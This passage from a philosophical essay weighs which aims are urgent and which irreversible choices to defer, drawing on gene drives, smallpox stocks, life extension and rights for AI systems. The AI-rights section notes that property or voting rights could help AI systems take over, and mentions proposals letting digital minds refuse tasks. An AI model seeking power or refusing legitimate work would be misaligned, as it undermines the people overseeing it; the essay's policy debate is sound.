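Popper's example of a dispute that reason cannot settle is a problem for the first step. Some people, he says, venerate violence and would find life without it shallow. The dispute is about whether violence is evil, so if reason cannot settle disputes about ends, it cannot settle all disputes about evils either. Popper can reply that agreement about evils only has to be easier to reach than agreement about ends. He says it is "not so very difficult" to agree on the most intolerable evils, although he supports this with reflection on ordinary experience rather than survey evidence.

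In many countries, people with rival ideals compete in elections rather than suppress one another, but Popper was thinking of governments that pursue one ideal over a long period. People's ideas change during that time, and leaders who have already demanded great sacrifices will be tempted to silence anyone who wants to turn back. The long reflection has no fixed goal, but it could have a similar problem. Its supporters would have to prevent irreversible choices for generations, and some people in those generations would want to make them.

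The claim that evils are concrete works well for poverty and unemployment, but it is less convincing for farm animals, which cannot describe what happens to them, and for an engineered pandemic that has not happened yet. If people agree on evils because they can see them and hear from the victims, their agreement will favour visible harms to people who can speak. Even when a harm is visible, people do not always recognise it as an evil. Williams notes that men in some societies have stoned their wives or daughters to death and believed that decency and honour required it.

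Popper seems right about the fourth step, which compares a concrete evil with a detailed blueprint. Sen similarly argues that people could agree that abolishing apartheid would reduce injustice without agreeing on what perfect justice would be. But ideals can also win wide support if they stay vague, as "freedom" and "equality" do. And people who agree that poverty and disease are both evils may still disagree about which is worse. Popper advised his listeners to choose what they considered the most urgent evil and try patiently to convince others, so he did not expect everyone to agree on the ranking beforehand.

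Agreement on an aim doesn't by itself show that governments should pursue it first, so Popper needs a further reason. One is that agreement helps to prevent violence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he also thought suffering makes a direct moral appeal for help, that there is no similar call to make a happy person happier, and that one person's pleasure cannot outweigh another's pain. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness minus suffering, reject this. People who think most value lies in the far future would also object to Popper's claim that our immediate duties are to the present generation and the next. If Popper relies on these claims, he takes a side in the dispute that hybrid plans try to avoid. Without them, he can still conclude that governments should start with the evils people already agree about, which is all a hybrid plan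 needs.

### Five aims and five moral views

The three tests become clearer when we apply them to particular aims. Consider five moral views:

- **Present people:** what matters is the welfare of people who exist now.
- **Total welfare:** what matters is the sum of happiness minus suffering, for every being that can feel, now or in the future.
- **Suffering first:** reducing suffering takes priority over creating happiness.
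- **Rights:** people must not violate anyone's rights, even to produce a better result.
- **Human dignity:** humans have a special worth that no animal or machine shares. Many who hold this view also value the natural course of a human life.

The verdicts below are rough, and people who hold these views would dispute some of them.

| Aim | Present people | Total welfare | Suffering first | Rights | Human dignity |
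|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending extreme poverty | For | For, unless animals suffer much more as a result | For, with the same worry | For, but divided on taxation | For |
| Preventing engineered pandemics | For | Strongly for | For, but divided on human extinction | For, with limits on surveillance | For |
| Ending factory farming | Mixed: lower disease risk, dearer meat | Strongly for | Strongly for | Depends on whether animals have rights | Against cruelty, divided on a ban |
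| Extending life | Strongly for | Mildly for | For curing painful diseases | Permitted, not required | Divided |
| Protecting AI systems that may be conscious | Little reason, unless they count as people | For, if they can feel | For, if they can suffer | Depends on whether they have rights | Mostly against |

Even ending extreme poverty, which looks like the safest aim here, can fail on views that count animals. People generally eat more meat as poor countries grow richer, which some people who work on animal welfare call the meat-eater problem. Suppose escaping poverty leads each person to eat ten more factory-farmed chickens a year. On a view that counts chickens, this does more harm than good if a chicken's life on the farm is more than a tenth as bad as a year out of poverty is good. Nobody knows how to make this comparison with confidence, but there are so many animals that even a small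 chance that they matter has a big effect on it. Williams considers the hundred million pigs that Americans slaughter each year. If pigs are a hundredth as conscious as humans, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, the slaughter is as bad as killing a million people a year.

Leaving people hungry would be a poor response. On the rights view, a hungry person's claim to food does not depend on what they will eat when they are richer. People in rich countries already eat much more meat per head, so it also seems unfair to make the poor bear the burden of protecting chickens. A government could relieve poverty and improve farm conditions together, which would do better across the five views than poverty relief alone. Designers of an urgent list should therefore test combinations of measures as well as single aims.

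Preventing pandemics has the widest support in the table, and the remaining disagreement is about extinction. Vinding argues in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* that death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated wishes it involves, and that failing to create a new person frustrates nobody. Someone with this view has strong reason to prevent a plague that kills millions. But if a plague caused extinction, they would not count the absence of later generations as a further loss, whereas on the total view it would be by far the greatest.

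The same disagreement affects life extension. Williams cites a remark by Bostrom that a one-year delay in curing old age would cause more extra deaths than there are people in Canada. For those who care about people alive now, this is an enormous loss. On Vinding's account, a cure matters because it prevents illness and thwarted plans, and the extra years do not add value in themselves. On the total view, a year of an old person's life counts no more than an equally good year of a new person's life. Longer lives might also help rulers hold on to power, which would make lock-in more likely.

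Ending factory farming lacks wide agreement but can still have high expected value. Someone who sees only a one-in-ten chance that chickens matter morally might still rank it near the top, because there are tens of billions of them. The case for protecting AI systems depends much more on the unsettled factual question of whether they can suffer. Many people would agree to protect these systems if they knew the systems could suffer. Without knowing, people could mistreat conscious beings or sacrifice human interests to protect machines that feel nothing. Funding research on consciousness would probably attract more agreement than granting AI systems legal rights now.

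The results also depend on which views the test includes. If an aim must be good on every view, anyone can disqualify it by adding a view that rejects it, such as that of Popper's admirers of violence. If a bare majority of views is enough, an aim that some people consider a grave wrong could qualify. Any workable test needs a threshold between these extremes, and someone has to choose both the threshold and the views.

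### Agreement on an end and agreement on the means

The verdicts in the table apply to ends, and people who agree on an end can still reject the means. Popper changed his mind about how to end poverty, though he still wanted to end it. In 1947 he proposed guaranteeing everyone a minimum income. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in later editions of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* he grew warier of direct state action, because it makes the state more powerful, and preferred to adjust the legal framework where possible.

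Legislators regularly use this gap between ends and means. Sunstein describes how they create regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety", then letting officials who took no part in the agreement decide what these words require. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) notes that such agreements can bring stability and flexibility but can also hide large disagreements about particular cases. A list of urgent aims that includes only "prevent engineered pandemics" leaves room to adapt, but it also hides the dispute over whether to create a laboratory agency that no country can leave.

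Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observes that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Designers of a hybrid plan could do the same by listing measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment, and testing each against the various moral views. Someone who would never accept a permanent agency might accept both measures. But the list would go out of date as technology changes, so the designers would still need to state the general aim so that later people could tell when a measure no longer served it.

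### Unpredictable long-run effects

Perhaps the grid is misleading because it leaves out most of the consequences. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about an action's distant effects. In the first kind, you have no more reason to expect a bad result than a good one, so you can ignore the effects. For example, helping an old man across the road may delay a driver, which could change whom the driver's children marry and have further effects for centuries. The second kind is more troublesome because there are real reasons on both sides. Saving children from malaria may change the size of the future population, which could be good or bad in several predictable ways, and nobody knows how to weigh them. The meat-eater problem is similar. If people eat more meat, farmers raise more animals, but they may also clear land and leave fewer wild animals, whose lives might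 be good or bad.

If the effects of all large actions are this unpredictable, then on any view that counts every consequence, nobody can say whether an aim is good overall. The objection also applies to deferring irreversible choices, because keeping options open has unpredictable effects too. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that if his case for cluelessness succeeds, it undermines the reasons for working on effective altruism's causes.

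In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding doubts that we are this clueless, but he offers two replies that would work even if we were. The first concerns people who are sure that only consequences matter but unsure which ones to count. Suppose they give 95 per cent probability to a view that counts all consequences, and 5 per cent to a view that counts only those they can realistically estimate. If they are clueless, only the second view can guide them, so they have reason to follow it despite its low probability.

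Vinding gives an example of the narrower view in which effects count for less the further off they are. If the population grows steadily, 99 per cent of the value that people can affect in this example lies within the next 700 years. Preventing pandemics and ending poverty could still be worthwhile aims over that period, although another way of discounting the future would give a very different horizon.

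This reply depends on leaving the clueless view out of the calculation. In the formula above, a person who has no idea whether an action is very good or very bad on the 95 per cent view cannot enter zero for it, because the unknown value could be far larger than everything else in the sum, which would make the total unknown too. Vinding therefore needs a rule for setting aside views on which an action can't be evaluated. Such a rule is reasonable, since people have to act somehow, but it goes beyond calculating expected value.

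Vinding's second reply appeals to virtue and does not depend on total consequences. He imagines a general who could immediately stop his soldiers from torturing people. A compassionate person would stop the torture even if nobody could predict the long-run effects. Vinding thinks virtue can also guide larger choices. If someone can save either 10 or 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive, saving the 1,000 is more compassionate. He treats virtue as a fallback for when other moral views give no guidance.

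I find this convincing for the torture case, but it helps less with a whole list of urgent aims. A compassionate person would want to relieve poverty and prevent pandemics, but compassion alone does not settle how to divide a budget between them. People who think only total consequences matter, and who are clueless about what those will be, would not accept that the aims are robust on their own view, but they would not object to them. That may be enough for practical agreement, because people who care about virtue, rights or foreseeable welfare have reasons to act, and those who are clueless have no reason to stop them.

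### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

Agreement among present moral views cannot reveal a wrong that all of them overlook. Williams points out that the Romans congratulated themselves on being civilised because, unlike the "barbarians", they had abolished human sacrifice. They also kept slaves and crucified people. If a Roman had drawn up a list of urgent aims from the moral views around him, he would probably have left out abolishing slavery.

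Williams thinks it likely that his own society is making a comparable mistake. Like MacAskill, he appeals to the track record of past societies, but he also argues that there are many ways to go wrong. A society could be mistaken about who has moral standing, what harms them, how to punish, how much to help foreigners or what it owes to future people. If someone is 95 per cent confident on each of 15 independent questions that their society is not doing something catastrophically wrong, the chance that it is right about all of them is only about 46 per cent (0.95 to the power of 15). This calculation is valid only if the questions are independent, and somebody with a bad method of moral reasoning might go wrong on many of them together. But Williams thinks that 15 questions is too few and that some of the risks are well above 5 per cent.

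An incomplete list of aims can still be right about the aims it includes. The Romans were right to abolish human sacrifice, and people today can relieve poverty without having found every other wrong. Omissions do more damage when pursuing a listed aim makes an unnoticed wrong worse, as relieving poverty might have harmed farm animals before anyone thought about them. People also cannot take precautions against every possible mistake. Williams notes that many mistakes have opposites, such as fighting too many foreign wars and fighting too few, that precautions compete for money, and that nobody can take precautions against a wrong they have not imagined.

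He recommends two general measures instead. Societies should make faster intellectual progress, both in ethics and in the sciences it depends on, and they should stay flexible enough to change course when they find a mistake. Flexibility requires wealth, because reform is expensive. If Americans decided to stop eating animals, half a million meat-processing workers would need new jobs. Flexibility also requires laws that later people can change. In 1861, Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which was never ratified. It would have permanently denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery. Its supporters had the urgent aim of preventing a civil war, but the amendment would have locked in a far greater wrong.

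These measures would belong on almost any list of urgent aims, because knowledge and flexibility are useful whatever people discover. But Williams suggests that societies might also consider living more austerely, giving up some privacy, and shifting medical care from prolonging the lives or easing the suffering of the elderly and dying to keeping people productive, if this would speed up progress. He admits that such measures might turn out to be wrongs that later generations have to reverse. Many people would reject the medical proposal outright, because easing the pain of the dying is one of the few aims that nearly every present moral view supports.

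## Which actions are urgent and which are irreversible

People can agree that an aim is good without agreeing on when to pursue it. Ending poverty and sending a probe to Jupiter may both be worthwhile, but ten more years of poverty would do far more harm than ten more years without a probe. A hybrid plan therefore needs definitions of urgency and irreversibility that apply to any aim, however good.

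### Urgency

An action is urgent when waiting causes a loss that grows over time and that nobody can repair later. If a government pays a pension a month late, it can add interest and leave the pensioner about as well off as if it had paid on time, but if it sends food aid a month late, extra food cannot help a child who died of hunger in the meantime.

An action's importance is how much it achieves in total. Suppose a health ministry can run only one programme a year. A new medical school would save 1,000 lives if the ministry starts building it this year and 990 if it starts next year. Vaccinating people against a current outbreak would save 100 lives this year and none next year. Building the school first would save 1,000 lives, while vaccinating first and then building the school would save 1,090. Let V(t) be what an action achieves if it starts after t years. Its importance is V(0),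 and waiting a year loses V(0) − V(1). That loss is 10 lives for the school and 100 for the vaccinations, so the ministry should vaccinate first even though the school is more important.

Some losses build up gradually, as malaria deaths do, while others happen all at once. A country that is slow to join a treaty negotiation may lose nothing until the day the talks close, and then lose its chance to shape the treaty. Sudden losses are easier to overlook because nothing seems to go wrong while people wait.

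### Irreversibility

Every action is irreversible in the trivial sense that nobody can change the past, so it is more useful to treat irreversibility as a matter of degree and ask what people lose, for how long, and how hard the loss would be to undo.

| Event | What people lose | For how long | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government raises a tax | Some income | Until a new law | A vote in parliament |
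| Farmers drain a wetland | Plants, birds, flood protection | Decades | Expensive restoration, perhaps incomplete |
| Governments adopt a permanent world constitution | The power to choose another system | As long as someone enforces it | Possibly a war |
| Scientists eliminate a species | The species and its role in nature | Probably for ever | Perhaps impossible |
| A child dies of malaria | A life | For ever | Impossible |

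A change is harder to undo once people rely on it, because undoing it would harm them. A parliament could abolish a pension in an afternoon, but people who had retired because of it would be left without an income.

Permanence is sometimes the goal, as it was for the doctors who eradicated smallpox. People have good reason to defer an irreversible choice only if they seriously doubt that it is right and can expect to learn more by waiting.

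### Waiting can also be irreversible

A death that people allow by waiting is at least as permanent as most of the acts that hybrid plans defer. A rule to defer whatever is irreversible therefore doesn't help people choose when both acting and waiting would cause permanent losses.

People who still think acting is more serious than not acting could appeal to the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. On many rights views, a scientist who releases an organism that ruins a fishery wrongs the people who fished there, while a scientist who fails to prevent a disease may wrong nobody. This argument is weaker for governments, which have a duty to protect their citizens, and people who care only about outcomes reject the distinction.

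Another reply is that a death takes away one person's future, while a permanent constitution limits everybody who comes later. This is a good reason to defer the constitution, but the argument depends on how many people are affected, so enough deaths could outweigh a small restriction on later generations.

Deferring an action is reversible only if people can still take the action later, can recover what they lose in the meantime, and will still be free to decide. Deferring space settlement comes close to meeting these conditions, because galaxies move out of reach so slowly. Deferring malaria prevention does not, because the people who die in the meantime cannot be brought back. Any deferral becomes irreversible if a small group seizes power during the wait, since other people are then no longer free to decide.

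### Which problems people cannot leave until later

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give criteria for problems that people should not leave to better-informed successors. They argue against the plan of building a superintelligence that pursues the goals people intend and then leaving everything else to it, though they think this makes sense for some problems. For example, if AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, searching for new drugs by hand today would produce them only a few years sooner.

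Other problems arise too early for superintelligence to solve. For example, a group might use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country before anyone has built superintelligence. Superintelligence could not then restore the balance of power, because the group would control it.

In other cases the problem comes late but an opportunity to solve it closes early. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three ways this can happen:

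- **Precedents.** Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones countries build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
- **Lead times.** Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and superintelligence would not necessarily make this much faster. Politicians and company heads also serve for years, so early decisions affect who is in charge when the technology arrives.
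- **Agreement before anyone knows who will win.** The United States and China could promise that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to make that promise.

The last of these depends on how much each country values a larger share of the world's resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose a country would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent share to a 20 per cent chance of everything. If the value of a share is the square root of its size, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. They admit it would be very hard to make such a guarantee credible.

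They also recommend early work that improves the help people get later, such as collecting data to train useful AI systems sooner, teaching officials to use them, and giving more people access to them.

Planners could use these criteria to sort problems in a hybrid plan. They would ask whether a problem will do serious damage before better-informed people can deal with it, whether a way of solving it will disappear by then, and whether work now would help those people decide well. If all three answers are no, the problem can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse put nanotechnology among the problems that can wait, although they want a few people to develop expertise in it.

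The rule is more specific than Ord's advice to wait until "sufficiently confident", and planners can apply much of it without settling moral questions. But they need to forecast when better-informed people will exist. For example, a planner would leave most medical research to superintelligence if they expected it in three years, but not if they expected it in forty.

The criteria also select problems that need attention now, but the actions that address them may not be safe to take now. The agreement between the United States and China would work only if neither country could back out, and a precedent that lasts 60 years is a mild form of lock-in. Planners should therefore also apply the test for irreversibility. When an opportunity is about to close, they should look for the least permanent measure that would keep it open.

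Sometimes the urgent action is an agreement to defer an irreversible one. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a treaty banning settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least temporarily or without widespread approval. Governments would have to agree on it before the first launch, because they might never catch a probe that had already left.

The criteria also apply to the laboratory agency. Engineered pandemics could arise early and treaties take years, so governments should begin negotiating soon. This does not yet justify a charter that no country can leave. A supporter could argue that countries will give up the right to leave only while none of them knows which will later want to. This is a serious argument, and requiring long notice before a country leaves would answer only part of it.

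### Gene drives against malaria

Releasing a gene drive against malaria is urgent but may be impossible to undo. UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* cites World Health Organization figures of 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, or about 1,670 deaths a day. Africa has the heaviest burden.

An animal normally passes a particular gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive raises this share to nearly all, so even a harmful gene can spread through a wild population. Target Malaria, a research consortium based at Imperial College London and the University of Oxford, has built a drive that stops female mosquitoes from producing eggs. Caged populations collapsed after researchers introduced it, according to News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations*. In December 2025 the consortium reported a second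 design, which also makes most of the offspring male. It eliminated caged populations of *Anopheles gambiae*, one of the four species responsible for most malaria transmission in Africa.

Nobody could recall the altered genes after a release, and they might spread across borders, as Dialogue Earth's *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix* points out. Researchers disagree about how much damage this would do. Federica Bernardini, who works on gene drives at Imperial, says environmental studies suggest that the four mosquito species are not keystone species, on which a whole ecosystem depends, and that other species may take over their roles. Ali Tapsoba, who represents a coalition in Burkina Faso that monitors biotechnology, wants a moratorium because having fewer mosquitoes could have unpredictable consequences. Bernardini may well be right, but her colleagues are developing the drive, so governments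 have good reason to want independent studies too.

Some gene drives are designed to limit themselves. *A Single Genetic Tweak Stops Mosquitoes from Spreading Malaria* (Roberts) describes a "phantom" drive from the University of California, San Diego, and Johns Hopkins University that spreads a natural gene variant and can then disappear. The variant stops malaria parasites from travelling through the mosquito's body. The mosquitoes survive, so no species is lost, but the population keeps the variant. The team worked with *Anopheles stephensi*, which is not one of Target Malaria's four target species.

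Scientists in Uganda are studying a more cautious option, a line of mosquitoes that produces more males but has no gene drive. The modification gives wild mosquitoes no advantage, so it tends to die out, and researchers would have to release large numbers to keep it going. This makes the method easier to reverse than a gene drive but more expensive to sustain.

UA.News reports that nobody has released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild. Target Malaria, a research consortium, hopes to run field trials in an African country by 2030. Burkina Faso suspended the consortium's work in August 2025 and later ended it, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Target Malaria said it had complied with national law since 2012. In May 2026, about 50 experts from 15 African countries met in Accra to discuss regulation. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control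 agency, wants countries to assess the evidence themselves and has asked who would be liable for harm and whether anyone could stop a release.

Governments can answer those legal questions now, because writing the rules will take years and commits nobody to a release. Scientists can also proceed from cage studies to trials of mosquitoes without a drive, and then to trials of self-limiting drives. A small trial of a self-sustaining drive is much harder to run. Holding it on a remote island would lower the chance that the genes escape, but any escape could turn the trial into a full release.

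### The last smallpox virus

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, declared it eradicated in 1980. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold live virus, and the Assembly has debated for decades whether to destroy it.

In 1996 the World Health Assembly set a date for destroying the smallpox virus (Forbes, *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again?*). In 1999 it allowed the laboratories to keep the virus for research until 2002 at the latest (WHO, *Smallpox eradication*, 2001). The research was still unfinished in 2002, so the Assembly authorised "further, temporary, retention" without a new date (World Health Assembly, *Smallpox eradication*, 2002). It planned to propose a date once the research allowed members to reach a consensus.

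Countries have not agreed on a date for destroying the remaining stocks of the smallpox virus. In 2011 the United States and Russia backed a five-year postponement. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that Iran led the countries that wanted immediate destruction, arguing that thieves might get hold of the virus and that scientists could make vaccines and drugs without it. The World Health Assembly agreed to a three-year postponement. In 2024 it endorsed keeping the virus for further research, with another review by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

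The reasons for waiting changed over this period. In 2011 the United States wanted more vaccine research. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that by 2018 most of its advisers thought new vaccines did not require live virus, except in studies they had already approved. They were divided on diagnostic tests, but most thought developers still needed the virus for antiviral drugs. American regulators had approved the first such drug, tecovirimat, that July, and the advisers wanted a second that worked differently. WHO reported in 2025 that the research had also helped with mpox, a related disease, and that in rare cases patients on long courses of tecovirimat had developed resistant infections.

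Waiting therefore produced useful knowledge, as we would expect from the argument from option value. It is less clear how much of that knowledge required live virus. *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026) cites a review that WHO commissioned in 2010, which concluded that the stocks served no essential public health purpose.

Keeping the smallpox virus is only partly reversible. The Assembly can always order its destruction later, but most people are not vaccinated against smallpox, and deaths from a leak would be permanent. WHO's inspectors have repeatedly judged the two laboratories secure. If the risk of a leak were one in a thousand each year, a figure chosen purely for illustration, a three-year extension would add a risk of about 0.3 per cent, and thirty years would add about 3 per cent.

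Destruction has also become easier to undo since 1996. Scientists have published the virus's genome and could use it to make the virus again. One team has already built horsepox, a related virus, from scratch. Destroying the stocks would therefore close off fewer options than it once did, but it would also give less protection, because somebody else could make the virus.

Forgotten samples also limit the protection. In 2014 staff at an American laboratory found 16 old vials, six of which contained live smallpox virus. Scientists sequenced all six, found a strain that nobody had seen before, and then destroyed the samples in front of WHO witnesses. The sequences preserved most of the scientific value, although a published sequence could also help someone rebuild the virus.

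Some countries bear this risk without gaining from the research. According to WHO's *Provisional summary record of the eleventh meeting* (2024), Thailand still wanted the stocks destroyed, and asked the countries in favour of keeping them to pay for affordable vaccines in developing countries. The United States would destroy them only once the world was prepared for an outbreak and they were no longer needed for research.

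### Life extension

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that rapid AI progress could bring medical advances that drastically extend healthy life. Anyone who dies before the treatments arrive loses the extra years for good, so extending healthy life is urgent on any view that gives those people's lives much weight.

The treatments would also be hard to withdraw. A patient can stop taking a drug, but a government could not take it away from everybody without causing them to die earlier than they otherwise would. A country might find after fifty years that the same few people still held most of its offices and property, but by then millions of voters would depend on the treatment. Even a small trial would leave patients with a strong claim to continued treatment.

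Legislators could allow the drug and change the institutions that would make very long lives dangerous, by introducing term limits for officials and taxes on very old fortunes. They should probably pass these measures early, because people accept limits more easily before they know whom the limits will bind. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point about rules on power.

Term limits would not deal with every effect of longer lives. New ideas might spread more slowly, because people who have held a view for a century may be reluctant to drop it. Nobody can measure this reliably until many people have lived much longer, so a government that refused the treatment until it had the evidence would never get that evidence.

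### Legal rights for AI systems

Nobody knows whether AI systems can suffer, so granting or withholding legal rights could do lasting harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a case for rights that stop others from interfering with digital people, such as the rights to hold property, make contracts and sue humans for harm. These might prevent great injustice and give AI systems peaceful ways to get what they want. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn against granting as many rights as possible, because some would give AI systems legitimate power and make it easier for them to take over. Rights could also restrict how researchers align AI.

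Some rights for AI systems would be much harder to withdraw than others. A parliament could repeal a ban on cruel experiments fairly easily. If AI systems could own property, they might come to control much of the economy and pay for campaigns against repeal. Voting rights would be harder still to withdraw, because a company can copy a digital mind, so AI voters could soon outnumber humans.

A cautious government could therefore begin by restricting what humans may do to AI systems, and leave property and votes until later. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose design standards that fit this approach. They suggest that sentient digital minds should be able to express their interests freely, refuse tasks for good reasons and say that they want to leave their situation. They think the most important work now is research on which rights would be desirable.

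Saved copies could make some decisions reversible. A company that stored a system before shutting it down could restart it if people later decided the shutdown was wrong. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a right to leave certain conditions permanently, which would forbid anyone to reload a copy that had objected. The company would then have to keep the copy unused or delete it.

If the work itself makes a system suffer, these protections may not be enough. People could lose a great deal if the work stopped, and scientists may not agree on which systems are conscious. MacAskill and Moorhouse think regulations arguably should not depend on such agreement. A government that waits for agreement may let the harm continue indefinitely.

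### Dividing an action into reversible stages

In each of these cases, people can take some steps now and put off others. Governments can write the rules for gene drives before anyone releases one, and protect AI systems before giving them votes. This works best when the early steps bring much of the benefit or provide information that could change the later decision. If no result from a cage trial could persuade scientists to stop, the trial would only delay the release.

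A condition can also determine when the next stage begins. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that restrictions on claiming resources in space could take effect only once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Governments could agree to this now without giving up much, and everyone could check whether the condition had been met. The American condition for destroying the smallpox virus is harder to apply, because countries can disagree for decades about whether the world is prepared.

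Some choices cannot be divided any further. Suppose scientists have finished the cage tests and a self-sustaining gene drive would prevent 200,000 malaria deaths a year, about a third of the 2024 total. Ministers could release it now or study it for another year. Suppose the ecological disaster they fear would be, on balance, as bad as 10 million deaths. Another year of study is then justified only if it has at least a 2 per cent chance of revealing that release would cause the disaster, because 2 per cent of 10 million is 200,000.

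Ministers would argue about both numbers, and some would refuse to measure damage to nature in human deaths. Waiting would not let them avoid the comparison, because another year of study would mean 200,000 more deaths even if they never compared the two harms. The mosquitoes could also spread to a neighbouring country with little malaria, where people might make the comparison quite differently.

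## Whether temporary measures stay temporary

Dividing an action into stages helps only if people can still stop after the first one. Critics of the long reflection doubt that they could, because making humanity safe may itself require permanent decisions about government, surveillance and technology.

Stocker applies this to nuclear war, which he considers the best understood of the existential risks. The danger comes mostly from politics, and he thinks removing it would take a radically different political order, perhaps a global government or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Such choices would also shape the people who later do the reflecting. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery in a society that depended on it. If people reached safety by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems, later philosophers would have a motive to conclude that those systems did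 not matter. The EA Forum entry on the long reflection adds that if reducing risk always conflicts with keeping options open, treating the two as separate stages may make no sense.

Countries have cut the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 without a world government, so people can greatly reduce a risk before settling how to govern the planet. But 12,000 warheads are still enough for a catastrophe, and Ord's plan depends on the risk staying low for good. The objection is therefore stronger against a plan like Ord's, which requires near-total safety, than against a list of urgent aims that requires only less danger.

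### Enforcing the wait

*‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson 2021) starts from ordinary change rather than catastrophe. Many small local choices are correlated, and within a few decades they add up to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost. For example, no one voted to build cities around the car, but getting rid of it now would mean rebuilding most of them. Hanson argues that preventing all such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. He thinks this coordination would deserve the name "world government". A forum thread, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, quotes the main passages.

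He also doubts that the wait would end. People who grew up in a static world of moral debate might come to see it as ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, and the regime could last forever.

One reader in the thread suggested a narrower rule that would allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that nobody could reverse even in principle. Someone replied that, with enough money and coordination, people could reverse almost anything except extinction, so the rule would forbid very little. Hybrid plans avoid both extremes by naming a few choices to defer. Hanson accepts that people might temporarily slow change in a few limited areas to gain time for especially important decisions, which is close to what a modest hybrid plan requires.

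The choice of areas matters. Another reader thought it unrealistic to fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding any treatment that extends life beyond 120 years, because too many people would want the treatment. The same reader thought people could delay technologies that are expensive to develop and offer individuals little. Unlike life extension, interstellar settlement fits that description.

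Stocker expects that even a wait on space exploration would be hard to maintain. The first group to explore the galaxy might gain so much that breaking the wait would be in its interest. If everyone knows this, they all expect somebody to break it, which makes waiting less valuable and increases the temptation to break it. He concludes that the reflection could not be completed unless authoritarian institutions stopped people from acting on their own interests.

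This conclusion goes too far if each country would prefer to wait provided the others do too. Suppose a country gains 10 by acting first, 15 if everyone waits, and nothing if another country acts first. It should wait if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that all the others will. If 200 others could act, and each is independently 99 per cent likely to wait, the chance that they all wait is about 13 per cent. If three others could act, and each is independently 90 per cent likely to wait, it is about 73 per cent. A treaty might therefore be enough to defer something that only a few governments can do, such as launching an interstellar probe. Preventing engineered pandemics is much harder, because many laboratories could eventually cause one, and it may take the kind of enforcement that Stocker fears.

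### Whether a static society could reflect well

Some critics worry that restricting physical progress would make people worse at moral reasoning. In war, trade and times of scarcity, people who misunderstand the world suffer for it. A merchant who misjudges customers loses money, but a philosopher who misjudges what is valuable may lose nothing. Without these pressures, ideas might spread because they are enjoyable, signal loyalty or help a group to claim resources. Engineering also trains people to follow a chain of reasoning and accept unwelcome results, which are useful habits in ethics. And if the economy stopped growing, people could get richer only at one another's expense, so they would put more effort into political struggles and use moral arguments to win them.

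Critics cite Japan, which closed itself to most foreign contact from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth and, they say, made no great intellectual advance as a result. This is weak evidence, because Japanese mathematicians did serious work in that period, and Seki Takakazu developed determinants at about the same time as Leibniz. Universities are a better example, because academics' careers depend heavily on the opinions of their colleagues, who may reward them for agreeing.

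MacAskill has suggested fairly free migration as a partial check, since people's moves give some evidence about which societies are better to live in. But he also wants to prevent any one culture from becoming strong enough to dominate the others, possibly by limiting the population of countries. The most attractive country might then have to close its borders, and people's moves would no longer provide evidence of its appeal.

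The stagnation argument applies mainly to a period of reflection that freezes the economy, which Ord does not propose. A hybrid plan that deferred interstellar settlement would not stop growth straight away either. The Sun's output is roughly a billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so even after we were using all of the Earth's sunlight, energy use could grow by 2 per cent a year for about a thousand years before it reached the Sun's full output. After that, the deferral would start to limit growth, and the critics' worry would apply to any wait of several thousand years.

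Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that the first country or company to claim the solar system's resources could outgrow everyone else and dominate them without a war. If people allow settlement within the solar system to avoid stagnation, they also need rules on who owns its energy.

### Ord's case for a few constraints

Ord grants that a commitment to avoid existential catastrophe is a form of lock-in. He replies that people should aim for the least lock-in overall, and may have to lock in a few constraints to achieve it. Extinction would remove every option, so a constraint that makes it less likely can preserve more options than it removes.

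Suppose a pandemic treaty closes off 1 per cent of the futures that people might later want, but cuts the chance of losing all of them from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. Without the treaty, people keep 95 per cent of their options on average. With it, they have a 98 per cent chance of keeping 99 per cent of them, or about 97 per cent on average, so the treaty is narrowly worth having. But if people needed ten such treaties for the same reduction in risk, and each closed off another 1 per cent of the remaining options, they would keep only about 89 per cent on average. Ord's reply therefore supports a short list of constraints, and designers have to add up the options that the whole list closes off. Counting options is also crude, since the missing 1 per cent could contain the best future.

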